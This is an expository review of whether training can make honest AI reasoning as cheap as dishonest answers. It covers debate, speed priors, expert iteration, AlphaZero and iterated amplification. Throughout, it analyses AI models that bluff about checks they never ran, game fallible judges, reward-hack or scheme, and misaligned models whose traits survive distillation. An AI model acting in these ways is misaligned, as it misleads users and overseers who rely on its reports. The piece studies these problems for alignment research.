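# Can training make honest reasoning cheap? Amortization and the cost gap between honest and dishonest answers

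## Why honest answers can cost more, and what it means to amortize the cost

In machine learning, amortization means doing a computation once, during training, so that the model doesn't have to repeat it for every question. This matters to AI safety because working out a true answer and defending it may take more computation than producing a false answer that looks good. If so, a developer who pushes a model to answer quickly may also be pushing it toward dishonesty. According to the amortization argument, training can address this problem by turning slow, honest reasoning into fast learned intuition, a mapping from question to answer that is stored in the model's weights and needs no written intermediate steps. Honest answers would then take hardly more computation than dishonest ones.

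A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights using many examples, and the developer pays for it once. Running the trained model on a question is called inference, and every question adds a new inference cost. For a given model, that cost grows roughly with the number of tokens the model writes, including the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning that many models now write before their answer.

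In training, a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answers to reward or penalize, usually with less time or ability than the question requires. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards, points out that human raters often struggle to evaluate complex answers. This leaves room for both honest and dishonest strategies. A model following an honest strategy reports what its own best computation supports, including its uncertainty. A model following a dishonest strategy gives answers that win the judge's approval, whether or not they are true. Each strategy is a policy across many questions, so a dishonest one will still produce many true answers, because judges often approve of the truth, and an honest one will sometimes produce wrong answers. A model can follow a dishonest strategy without intending to deceive, for example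 if it has merely learned to guess in a confident tone.

Training can reward illegitimate shortcuts even when the answer key is reliable. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models use such shortcuts to reach correct results on science benchmarks because, when the reward is for matching the final answer, a derivation and a lucky search earn the same reward and giving up earns none, so the rational policy is to guess and then check the guess.

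Debate is a well-known proposal for helping a weak judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a training game in which two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. After training, a model can answer without a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. However, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in earlier versions of the game, a dishonest strategy that takes little computation can force an honest opponent into an intractable computation.

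### The cost gap

Suppose a developer gives a model two thousand lines of payroll software and asks whether the program is correct. The reply "Yes, I traced the main paths and the edge cases, and they all work" takes about twenty tokens whether or not the model traced anything. To say this honestly, the model has to follow the code through leap years, part-time contracts, refunds, and perhaps a library whose behavior changed between versions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who also use code review as their example, note that it is hard to spot bugs directly by reading, although a reviewer can often estimate from the code's structure where they are likely to be.

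The model can honestly reply "I have not checked", which takes few tokens, but a judge who wanted a verdict will score that reply lower, with good reason. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise a debater could plead ignorance on everything. That argument also takes tokens. Comparing token counts is therefore informative only when the honest and dishonest answers earn the same reward from the judge.

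Write $C_H(r)$ for the lowest inference cost, averaged over questions, at which the honest strategy earns an average reward $r$, and $C_D(r)$ for the same quantity under the dishonest strategy. The cost gap is

$$G(r) = C_H(r) - C_D(r).$$

A positive gap means it takes more work to earn the same reward honestly than dishonestly. Its size depends on the judge and the questions. If the judge runs the payroll program against last year's records, an assurance alone no longer earns approval, and the dishonest strategy has to do the work of producing code that passes this test.

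Dishonest answers can also take more work than honest ones. Irving and colleagues built a website on which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. In informal play they found it extremely difficult to lie. Each lie needs another to support it. A liar who calls a cat's green eye a blade of grass must then explain why there is no green above or below it. Dishonest answers can also be long. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says that raters may mistake length for thoroughness, and that models trained for accuracy and consistency can start producing repetitive thoughts and useless self-corrections that only look like deep thinking. If the judge likes length, the dishonest strategy is to pad the answer. Whether dishonesty is easier therefore depends on the judge and the question. The problem arises in cases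 like the payroll one, where a short assurance goes unchecked.

The arithmetic from here on uses invented round numbers. An honest answer takes 10,000 tokens and a dishonest one takes 80, a gap of 9,920 tokens. The judge approves of both answers.

### How pressure for speed turns the gap into an incentive

A positive gap does no harm when training ignores how much compute the model uses, since the honest and dishonest strategies then earn the same reward. The gap matters under a speed penalty, meaning any pressure in training to use less compute at inference, such as a fixed compute budget, a length penalty or a prior that favors fast programs.

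Under a fixed budget of, say, 4,000 tokens per answer, the dishonest strategy is unaffected, while the honest model runs out of tokens before it finishes checking. It can then only give a partial check and say it is unsure, which earns less reward. This happens whenever the limit falls between what the two strategies need, however small the gap. Debate theorists have tried to design methods that avoid this problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require that the honest debater be able to win within a bounded running time even when the opponent has no time limit. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), this requirement limits the class of problems the method covers.

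A length penalty works by degrees. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form for reasoning models, where $L$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\gamma$ is a small constant:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a perfect answer key determines the reward, a false answer earns nothing, and brevity raises the reward only among correct answers. If a fallible judge determines it, a short false answer that the judge approves earns more than a long true one. With $\gamma = 0.00001$, an honest answer of 10,000 tokens that the judge always approves earns 0.9, while a dishonest answer of 80 tokens earns 0.9992 whenever the judge approves it. The dishonest strategy therefore earns more on average unless the judge catches it almost one time in ten.

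Developers have run into milder versions of this problem even when lying wasn't involved. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often degrades performance. *APR* (2026) attributes this partly to penalties that apply to the whole response, and so penalize necessary steps along with redundant passages. Responses can also become shorter without an explicit length penalty. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes training a model by reinforcement learning on a verification task, with a basic reward that depended only on the final verdict. After about 70 training steps, the average length of finished responses dropped sharply, and the model began guessing from heuristics. The eventual fix was to add a bonus for length, but only when the verdict was right.

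Priors that favor fast programs are the most abstract form of speed penalty, and they come from the theory of prediction. A prior is a weighting of hypotheses before any evidence arrives. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, building on a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber from 2002, define one that gives a string of data $x$ the weight

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

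where the sum runs over all programs $p$ that output $x$, $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits and $t(p,x)$ is its running time. Doubling a program's running time halves its contribution, exactly as one extra bit of length would. If one treats tokens as steps, an honest program that takes 10,000 of them gets 1/125 of the weight of an equally long dishonest program that takes 80. To draw level it would have to be about seven bits shorter. Nobody trains a language model by computing this sum, which Filan and colleagues prove impossible in polynomial time. It serves as an idealized picture of what a training process with a taste for quick solutions would prefer.

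Some safety researchers, however, have recommended speed priors as a cure for dishonesty. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review on the Alignment Forum, explains that planning to deceive takes one more step than planning to do the task, so a tight limit on computation might remove that step. Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in *Scheming AIs* (2023) about models that play along in training in order to gain power later. Such a model spends effort deciding to scheme and checking whether now is a good moment to defect, which a model without such plans doesn't need to do. A speed penalty could well discourage scheming and encourage bluffing in the same training run, because a schemer thinks more than the task requires, while the payroll bluffer thinks less. The Alignment Forum review also lists shortcuts among the objections to speed priors.

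### What amortization is

If honest answers take too much work each time, one remedy is to reuse work already done. Research on probabilistic reasoning calls this amortized inference. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) starts from the observation that standard inference algorithms are memoryless. They treat each query separately, so answering the same query twice takes as much work as answering two different ones. People can reuse what they have already worked out. Most viewers of a certain blotchy black-and-white picture need a long time to find the dalmatian in it, but afterward they recognize it at once. Queries rarely repeat exactly, though, and the eye never receives quite the same image twice. Gershman and Goodman therefore defined the problem of amortized inference as how to reuse inferences flexibly to answer a variety of related queries.

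They also tested whether people do this. In one experiment, 146 participants read about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and estimated whether particular officers would defect. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a component. When the easier question came first, participants' answers to it helped predict their answers to the harder one, with a modest correlation of 0.28. When the harder question came first, the correlation disappeared. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already met its component. But reuse complicates the argument about honesty, because participants who misjudged the easier question tended to carry that error into the harder one.

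Machine learning adopted a stronger form of the idea. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described it as doing computation up front so that a wide range of queries can be answered quickly. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, 2016) used that computation to train neural networks, which can then handle a new observation in one quick pass, where older methods would solve the problem from scratch. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the example of a small image model whose learned component does in 0.4 milliseconds what would otherwise take about 8 seconds of numerical search at the same quality, a speedup that Amos puts at 25,000-fold.

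Usually, though, some quality goes missing. Let $x$ be a question from the training distribution, $u(a,x)$ the quality of answer $a$ to it, and $f_\theta$ a learned function with weights $\theta$. The amortization gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a u(a,x)\Big] \;-\; \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[u\big(f_\theta(x),x\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the average quality when we find the best answer to each question separately. The right-hand term is the highest average quality that a single set of weights can reach across all the questions. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning*, describe the step from left to right as pulling the maximum out of the average. The gap can never be negative, because someone who solves each question separately can always copy the shared function's answer. For honesty, the left-hand term is the quality that the slow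 honest computation reaches.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured such gaps in networks that compress images into a short code. The network's encoder estimates the code for any image in one pass. They compared these estimates with codes they had optimized image by image. The loss, in nats (a unit of log-likelihood), was 1.3 for handwritten digits, 4.2 for pictures of clothing and 37.5 for small photographs of objects and animals. Its share of the total inference error rose from about half to over 70 percent. A larger encoder narrowed the gap on the digits and the clothing but did not close it. The measurements used images from the training set, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the loss. These networks were tiny by present standards, and the figures do not transfer to language models, but the tendency to lose more on harder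 material by using one shared function might. Amos similarly finds that full amortization tends to work best when the solutions are predictable and the range of problems is not too large. For other cases he describes semi-amortized methods, which use learning to guide a short search at run time.

Other ways of saving computation can look like amortization. Caching an answer helps only when the same question comes back. The simplest mechanism in Gershman and Goodman also uses a cache, but it stores a component that many different questions share and can recombine. Cutting repetition to shorten a model's written reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 3,000 is useful, but the model still generates those 3,000 tokens on every question, and the work has not necessarily moved into the weights. If the cuts remove real checks, accuracy falls. Training has absorbed the work only if the steps disappear and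 the answers stay as good, which token counts alone cannot establish. Faster hardware speeds up both strategies in the same proportion, so the honest answer still takes 125 times as much computation as the dishonest one. A time limit in seconds may no longer matter, but a penalty on tokens has the same effect as before.

### The break-even point

Suppose now that a developer has the slow honest system answer a million questions and trains a fast model to reproduce the answers. This is distillation, and iterated amplification, a scheme for building ever stronger honest systems, repeats the step many times. The fast model answers in 100 tokens. Generating the training data costs a million times 10,000 tokens, or 10 billion. Every later question saves 9,900 tokens, so the developer recovers the outlay after

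$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{10{,}000 - 100} \approx 1.01 \text{ million questions,}$$

leaving aside the cost of the training run itself. When the fast answer is this much cheaper than the slow one, the break-even point always lies just above the number of training examples. After 100 million questions the average cost, data included, is 200 tokens per question. A widely used model reaches such volumes easily; a specialist one might not.

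The break-even point concerns the developer's bill. A speed penalty counts only the tokens used at inference, so the gap it measures between the honest and dishonest answers falls from 9,920 tokens to 20 as soon as the fast model exists. The table calculates the penalties described above using the honest answer's old and new token counts, keeping the dishonest answer at 80 tokens.

| | Honest answer costs 10,000 tokens | Honest answer costs 100 tokens |
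|---|---|---|
| Cost gap | 9,920 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Fits a budget of 4,000 tokens | No | Yes |
| Approval rate above which dishonesty pays better under the length penalty | 90.1% | 99.98% |
| Weight under the speed prior, relative to an equally long dishonest program | 1/125 | 4/5 |

In the right-hand column, honesty is the better policy under the length penalty even if the judge catches only one dishonest answer in a thousand. But the whole column assumes that the fast answers are as accurate as the slow ones. If they are less accurate, the two strategies no longer earn equal reward, and the honest one needs more computation to make up the difference. If the fast model recognizes that its intuition is unreliable on one question in ten and reasons at full length there, it uses an average of 100 plus 1,000 tokens, and the gap is 1,020. That is still much smaller than 9,920, but about nine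 tenths of the remaining tokens are spent on the questions where amortization failed. A model that cannot recognize those questions is worse off, since it will give wrong answers to them while believing they are right.

### The argument in five premises

The amortization argument concludes that, after enough training, pressure for speed no longer favors dishonesty. It needs all of the following:

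1. **Honest computation can be compiled.** Some setting of the weights lets a fast model give nearly the answers that the slow honest computation would give, so that the amortization gap is small.
2. **Training will compile it.** Distillation, or ordinary gradient training without any special scheme, finds such weights, even though honest answers are still slow at the outset and any speed penalty is already working against them.
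3. **Dishonesty does not get cheaper by as much.** The training that brings an honest answer down from 10,000 tokens to 100 does not give the dishonest strategy an equal advantage, whether in fewer tokens or in more approval for the same tokens.
4. **The compiled answer still wins the judge's approval.** A judge who accepted a conclusion on the strength of 10,000 tokens of working also accepts it without the working, or the model can produce a sufficient defense cheaply when the judge asks for one.
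5. **It holds on new questions.** The fast honest answer stays accurate on questions that share few regularities with those in training, or the model notices that it has left familiar ground and can afford to slow down.

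## Distilling search and deliberation into a fast model

The clearest evidence that a fast model can learn to reproduce the results of slow computation comes from board games. A game program can search ahead through many possible continuations before it moves, or it can use a neural network to choose a move directly from the position. Searching ahead usually gives better moves but takes far more computation. In 2017 two research groups independently published programs in which each method improves the other. Iterated amplification, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed, uses a similar loop for questions whose answers can't be scored by fixed rules.

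### The training loop in games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version expert iteration. A slow expert searches, and a fast apprentice learns to imitate it. The expert is a Monte Carlo tree search, a program that simulates thousands of games from the current position, spends more simulations on moves that have been going well, and finally plays the move it has explored most. The apprentice is a neural network that gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. Anthony and colleagues compare it to human intuition and the search to deliberate reasoning. One round of training has four steps:

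1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, and the program records how the search divided its simulations among the moves.
3. The apprentice trains to reproduce those divisions.
4. The improved apprentice steers the expert's next searches toward promising moves, so the next round has better examples to imitate.

The third step minimizes a policy loss. For a position $s$ it is

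$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{a} \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log p_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that tried move $a$, $n(s)$ is the total, and $p_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the network's probability for that move. The loss is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. If the search spent 6,000 of 10,000 simulations on one move and 4,000 on another, the network trains toward 60 and 40 percent, and so it also learns that the choice was close.

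In the board game Hex, where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, Anthony and colleagues trained one network on how a search divided its simulations among possible moves and another only on the move the search finally chose. Each network failed to predict the search's favorite move about 47 percent of the time. But the network trained on the full division was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system for games in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. After training on three more batches of positions, it used a single pass per move and won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had been imitating.

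A fast model can play as well as the slow system it copies while often choosing different moves, because many positions have several good ones. Honest answers allow less variation. If the slow system concludes that the payroll program has a bug and the fast model says it has none, the fast model is wrong.

The apprentice also improved the search. When it guided the simulations, the search won 97 percent of its games against the unguided version. Doubling the number of simulations without the apprentice produced a win rate of only 56 percent.

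Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used the same loop on a much larger scale for their program AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then extended it to other games as AlphaZero. The full loss there is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

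The middle term is the policy loss again, with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for the search's shares and $\mathbf{p}$ for the network's probabilities. In the first term, $v$ is the result the network predicts and $z$ is the actual result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The last term discourages large weights. The rules of the game determine $z$, so if the search persistently overrates a kind of position, training on the lost games will move the network's predictions back toward the actual results. Most questions we would want answered honestly have no result like $z$ to train on.

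After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess engine, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's learned evaluation replaced much of the search, though each evaluation required more computation.

The network had not replaced all of the search. The AlphaGo Zero team also tested their network alone, always playing its most probable move. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had beaten the European champion using search and 176 graphics processors. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Part of that difference comes from the test, which allowed five seconds of search per move, while the searches that the network learned to imitate took about 0.4 seconds. But the training loop also maintains the difference, because a better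 network improves the search. Training can therefore enable a fast model to give an honest answer of fixed quality, but a judge who always compares that answer with the best slow answer available will still find it worse.

### How much search training can replace

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training compute can replace compute used during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards of different sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the largest board, 9×9, selected snapshots played using search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, where each node is one position examined. With ten times the training compute, an agent could keep the same rating using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until its search was down to the minimum of a single node.

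At that rate, eliminating a 512-node search takes about 200 times as much training compute. If language models followed the same rule, cutting the hypothetical honest answer from 10,000 tokens to 100 would take about 50 times as much, but a result about Hex cannot establish that they do. The rate surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less compute during a game than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

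Jones also found that the minimum training compute for perfect play at Hex rose sevenfold with each step up in board size. A nine-by-nine board is small enough for the best agents to match a program that plays perfectly. If the compute needed to train a fast model to reason honestly grows at a similar rate as questions get harder, training could remove the extra computation that honest answers require for routine questions long before it does so for difficult ones.

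In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) studied chess, where perfect play is out of reach. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates took 50 milliseconds each, or roughly 8,864 days on a single processor. They trained networks with up to 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move and plays the best one, without exploring the moves that could follow.

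The largest network earned a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299. The table gives the programs' ratings from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among them, and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each solved completely. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program trained the same way as AlphaZero.

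| Player | Searches? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 at 50 ms per move, the engine they imitated | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
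| Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Memorization cannot explain these results, since fewer than 2 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The networks learned something general about what Stockfish's search would find. Still, the largest network finished 412 Elo points behind Stockfish, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score less than one point in ten games. Leela's network plays better without search than any of the three networks, yet it still gains 440 Elo points when it searches. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether larger networks would close the gap. With the number of parameters held fixed, adding layers stopped helping at about 16.

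The 270-million-parameter network plays without search, but Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractical in terms of speed and expect them to do poorly in computer tournaments with limited compute. Stockfish is very fast software, so replacing its search with a large network can increase the compute needed for each move. This limits what the study can show about compute savings, because removing the intermediate steps reduces inference compute only if the network that replaces them needs less than the steps did.

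The network also sometimes failed to win games even when it correctly rated its position as winning. When several moves all looked nearly certain to win, it could switch between plans because it evaluated each position separately, with no memory of its earlier plan. To prevent this, the team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network gave them all a win probability above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed this.

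### Iterated amplification, step by step

A game's rules supply the final result that corrects the search. Nothing comparable tells a city which of two public transit designs is better, and waiting ten years to see would be a slow way to train a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks of this kind, which a person can neither do nor judge unaided. They write $H$ for a human expert, $X$ for the model in training, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the slow system made of the human and several copies of the model. It works as follows:

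1. $H$ receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help. For the transit designs this might be the cost of each, or how many people would use them.
2. A copy of $X$ answers the subquestion. $H$ reads the answer and asks the next one, up to a fixed number.
3. $H$ combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. $X$ trains to give that answer directly, without the subquestions. This is the distillation step.
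5. The improved $X$ goes back into the first step, where its copies can now handle harder subquestions.

Since a person's time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate how $H$ chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and it produces most of the training data. The decomposition need not be efficient, because even if ten copies working together do only slightly better than one alone, $X$ can still learn from their answers. OpenAI, where the three did this work, describes the process as starting from small tasks that people can do and building up a training signal for larger ones. Expert iteration, by contrast, reinforces a signal that already exists.

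One of the tasks in the 2018 experiments is small enough to follow by hand. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that moves the numbers 1 to 8 around: 1 goes to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The question is where 1 ends up after five moves, written $\sigma^5(1)$. $H$ can look up a single move, and knows how to split a long sequence of moves in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

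In the first round, $X$ answers at random, so it can't reliably give $H$ the value of $\sigma^2(1)$ that $H$ needs to make progress on $\sigma^5(1)$. But $H$ can work out two moves without help by looking up each one. Since 1 goes to 3 and 3 goes to 5, $\sigma^2(1) = 5$. Likewise, $H$ finds that $\sigma^2(5) = 7$. $X$ trains on many such questions and answers until it can give the result of two moves directly.

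In the second round, $H$ returns to $\sigma^5(1)$. It asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(1)$ and gets 5, then asks for $\sigma^2(5)$ and gets 7. It looks up the last move, from 7 to 4, and answers 4. $X$ then trains on the question "$\sigma^5(1)$?" with the answer 4, along with other questions of the same difficulty. Afterward, $X$ can answer 4 directly, and its output doesn't include the intermediate values 5 and 7.

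Each round roughly doubles the number of moves within reach, from 3 to 7, 15, 31 and then 63. Written out in full, the splitting procedure needs 63 lookups for $\sigma^{63}$, while the trained model answers without asking any subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expect the model to discard the decomposition and perhaps to learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

### What the experiments found

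Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five artificial tasks. One required repeated moves of this kind. In the other four, the model had to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of other variables, add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and identify which labeled group a point belonged to. The largest problems involved 64 elements. A hand-coded program replaced the human. It could split each problem into parts, but solving any of them by splitting recursively would have been inefficient.

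The comparison was ordinary supervised learning on the same tasks, which trains the model on correct answers from the start. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks without those answers, and needed at most modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question because the slow system had to generate the training targets. It called the decomposing program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. If a person supplied the guidance instead of a program, that difference would determine whether the training was affordable.

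$X$ was always slightly less accurate than the slow system it imitated, and the slow system was slightly less accurate on problems at one level than $X$ was on the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. These losses can accumulate. If each distillation added 1 percent of new errors, every question needed two correct subanswers, and nothing repaired earlier mistakes, the model would get only about 73 percent of the hardest questions right after five rounds. In the experiments, training continued on easy and hard questions together, so the model could correct early mistakes before much depended on them.

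When subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the slow system returned a question mark instead of an answer, which is a very simple way of admitting ignorance. $X$ learned to predict these question marks as well. Christiano and colleagues excluded them when measuring whether $X$ was ready for harder problems, because they are easy to predict and don't show mastery of the task.

These experiments show that repeated decomposition and distillation can work when good decompositions are available. They cannot show that people can decompose messy real questions, as Christiano and colleagues point out. They also required a suitable set of training questions, because the model must practice on the subquestions as well as on the questions people care about. In a realistic application, somebody would have to construct that set.

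### The claim of ordinary speed

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's proposal, says that he wants the final model to compete with conventionally trained agents in the time and resources it uses when it runs. The post describes this goal as reasonable because the result is another learned model, trained by an unusual procedure. A network of fixed size uses the same computation per pass whatever its weights are, and the human, the copies and the subquestions are needed only during training. The post describes the resources needed for that training as a more open question.

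If this works, it is the most direct answer to the cost gap. Christiano and colleagues describe the final model as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. The honest strategy would draw on that team's deliberation while using only the compute of a quick reply, so a speed penalty would have little effect on it. But this assumes two models of equal size, and the chess networks show that the distilled model can need to be larger. If the honest answers only fit into a network ten times as large, each reply takes about ten times as much compute, even with no written reasoning.

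### Does distillation preserve honesty or only outputs?

The guest post lists as its first requirement that distillation robustly preserve alignment, meaning that the fast model acts as the slow system would have acted without losing important parts of what the human values. For honesty this is the weak step. Distillation minimizes something of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q \sim D}\Big[ d\big(X_\theta(Q),\ \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)(Q)\big) \Big],$$

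where $D$ is the distribution of training questions and $d$ measures how far the fast answer is from the slow one. The formula contains only answers, and only answers to questions drawn from $D$. Imagine one model that has learned to estimate what is true and another that has learned to estimate what $H$ would conclude. As long as $H$ reaches the right conclusion on every training question, the two models get the same score. They part ways where $H$ would be mistaken, and there the second model gives the answer that $H$ would approve.

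Even a perfect copy of an honest answer can be dishonest. Suppose the slow system traces the payroll program and reports, "I traced the main paths and the edge cases, and they all work." Distillation teaches the fast model to write the same sentence without tracing anything, so its answer is identical to the bluff. The verdict may well be right, since the model has learned from millions of programs that somebody did trace, but the description of how it reached that verdict is false. A careful developer would distill the verdict and a probability, and leave out the description of work the fast model will not do. The probability would have to reflect the fast model's accuracy, which is lower than the slow system's.

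Critics disagree about how serious the problem is. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* mostly critiques the amplification step. It has no real objection to distillation, treats its success as an empirical matter, and notes only that distillation may introduce small errors. Whether small errors are harmless depends on where they fall. A fast model is still honest if it is a little less accurate on everything and discloses this, but it has become less honest if its errors cluster where the judge cannot check, even if its average error is the same.

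The training method also matters. The 2018 experiments trained the fast model to imitate the slow system's answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would instead use the slow system to score answers and train the fast model to maximize the score. In a discussion below *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, one commenter argues that imitation is safe and scoring is not. The objection has force, because maximizing a score rewards answers that the slow system wrongly approves, which brings back the problem of a fallible judge. Imitation avoids that incentive, but the fast model may not be able to reproduce the slow system's answers in full, and training then determines which parts are lost.

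Supporters can reply that this scheme gives the judge an unusual advantage. At every stage, the judge is the amplified system, which is somewhat more capable than the model it trains because it consists of a human and several copies of that model with more time. A payroll reviewer who can assign ten copies to different parts of the program is harder to fool than one who reads a single reply. But this advantage depends on the earlier rounds having gone well, because if copies of $X$ already share a tendency to mislead, consulting more of them will not expose it.

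The reply also assumes that honest parts make an honest whole. Suppose $H$ asks ten copies about ten sections of the payroll code, every copy truthfully reports that its section works, and the bug lies in how two sections interact. The combined answer is false even though every copy told the truth. This mistake is innocent, but the same structure could hide worse ones. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered money for objections to his approach. The largest of the listed awards, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, from small pieces of work. Another $3,000 went to a commenter who argued that making the system secure against manipulation is likely to be harder than it looks. Both objections concern the slow system before it is distilled, so if they are right, a faithful distillation would preserve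 its flaws.

Distillation could remove bad traits as well as transmit them. Redwood Research's more recent *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a developer who suspects that a capable model is seriously misaligned. The developer trains a weaker, trusted model on selected examples of the capable model's work. The capable model can easily produce examples of any kind, so the developer can choose situations in which it behaves well and filter out suspicious examples. A model that learned to cheat during its original training might then pass on its skill without the cheating. Unlike in ordinary compression, the two models may be equally large and slow, but the question of what carries over is the same.

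Redwood Research gives several reasons why the filtering might fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to detect. Even if every example is harmless, together they may contain enough information about the original model for training to rebuild a similar internal structure, with the same faults. Or the fault may come from a general tendency of training that the new run repeats. If hidden traits can carry over, that is worrying when the slow system is dishonest, but somewhat encouraging when it is honest, since good traits might also spread beyond the sampled questions. Redwood rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising.

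It also suggests checking the new model by questioning it during distillation, when there may be a period in which it already understands that an example contains sabotage but has not yet learned to conceal such things. Other researchers would like a firmer guarantee. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists safe distillation among the problems that the Alignment Research Center hopes to address with "heuristic explanations," a proposed formal way of accounting for a network's behavior. However, if extra safeguards make the honest model noticeably weaker than one distilled without them, the developer again has a reason to prefer the less careful version.

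The 2018 experiments do not bear on this dispute. In each of the five tasks, the slow system was a short program that was not optimized for approval, and the approved answer was also the true one whenever the decomposition worked. A useful test would need questions on which a judge can be wrong in a predictable direction, a slow system that usually avoids the error, and a fast model trained on that system's answers. It would show whether the fast model gives the true answer or the one the judge prefers. The tasks involving games and algorithms could measure only skill, and they show that distillation can preserve it.

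### What has been tried since

Researchers have adopted parts of the scheme more often than the whole. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes decomposition as the basis for several lines of work, including summarizing long texts piece by piece, and cites a finding that splitting up questions can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. It also reports that decomposition fails when subtasks are vague or lose their context. It leaves open which tasks can be usefully divided and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are. Christiano and colleagues left similar questions open in 2018.

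Some methods avoid decomposition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is meant for tasks that are hard to decompose. Experts in different fields each say only that an answer does not belong to their own field, and training combines many of these weak negative judgments. *EnsemW2S* (2025) still builds a strong supervisor from weak ones. It trains several weak models, combines their predictions token by token, and uses the result to supervise a stronger student, which improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data. However, no human directs the combination, and the student is a different, stronger model rather than the next version of the models being combined.

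*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the name "Distillation and Amplification" for a pipeline that differs from Christiano's scheme. It trains a model to use software tools, with 5 million examples from a larger DeepSeek model. A critic comments on failed attempts, and the student trains to produce the corrected version. In Christiano's scheme, the teacher is built from copies of the student and improves along with it, whereas this teacher is a separate model whose honesty or dishonesty was settled before the process began.

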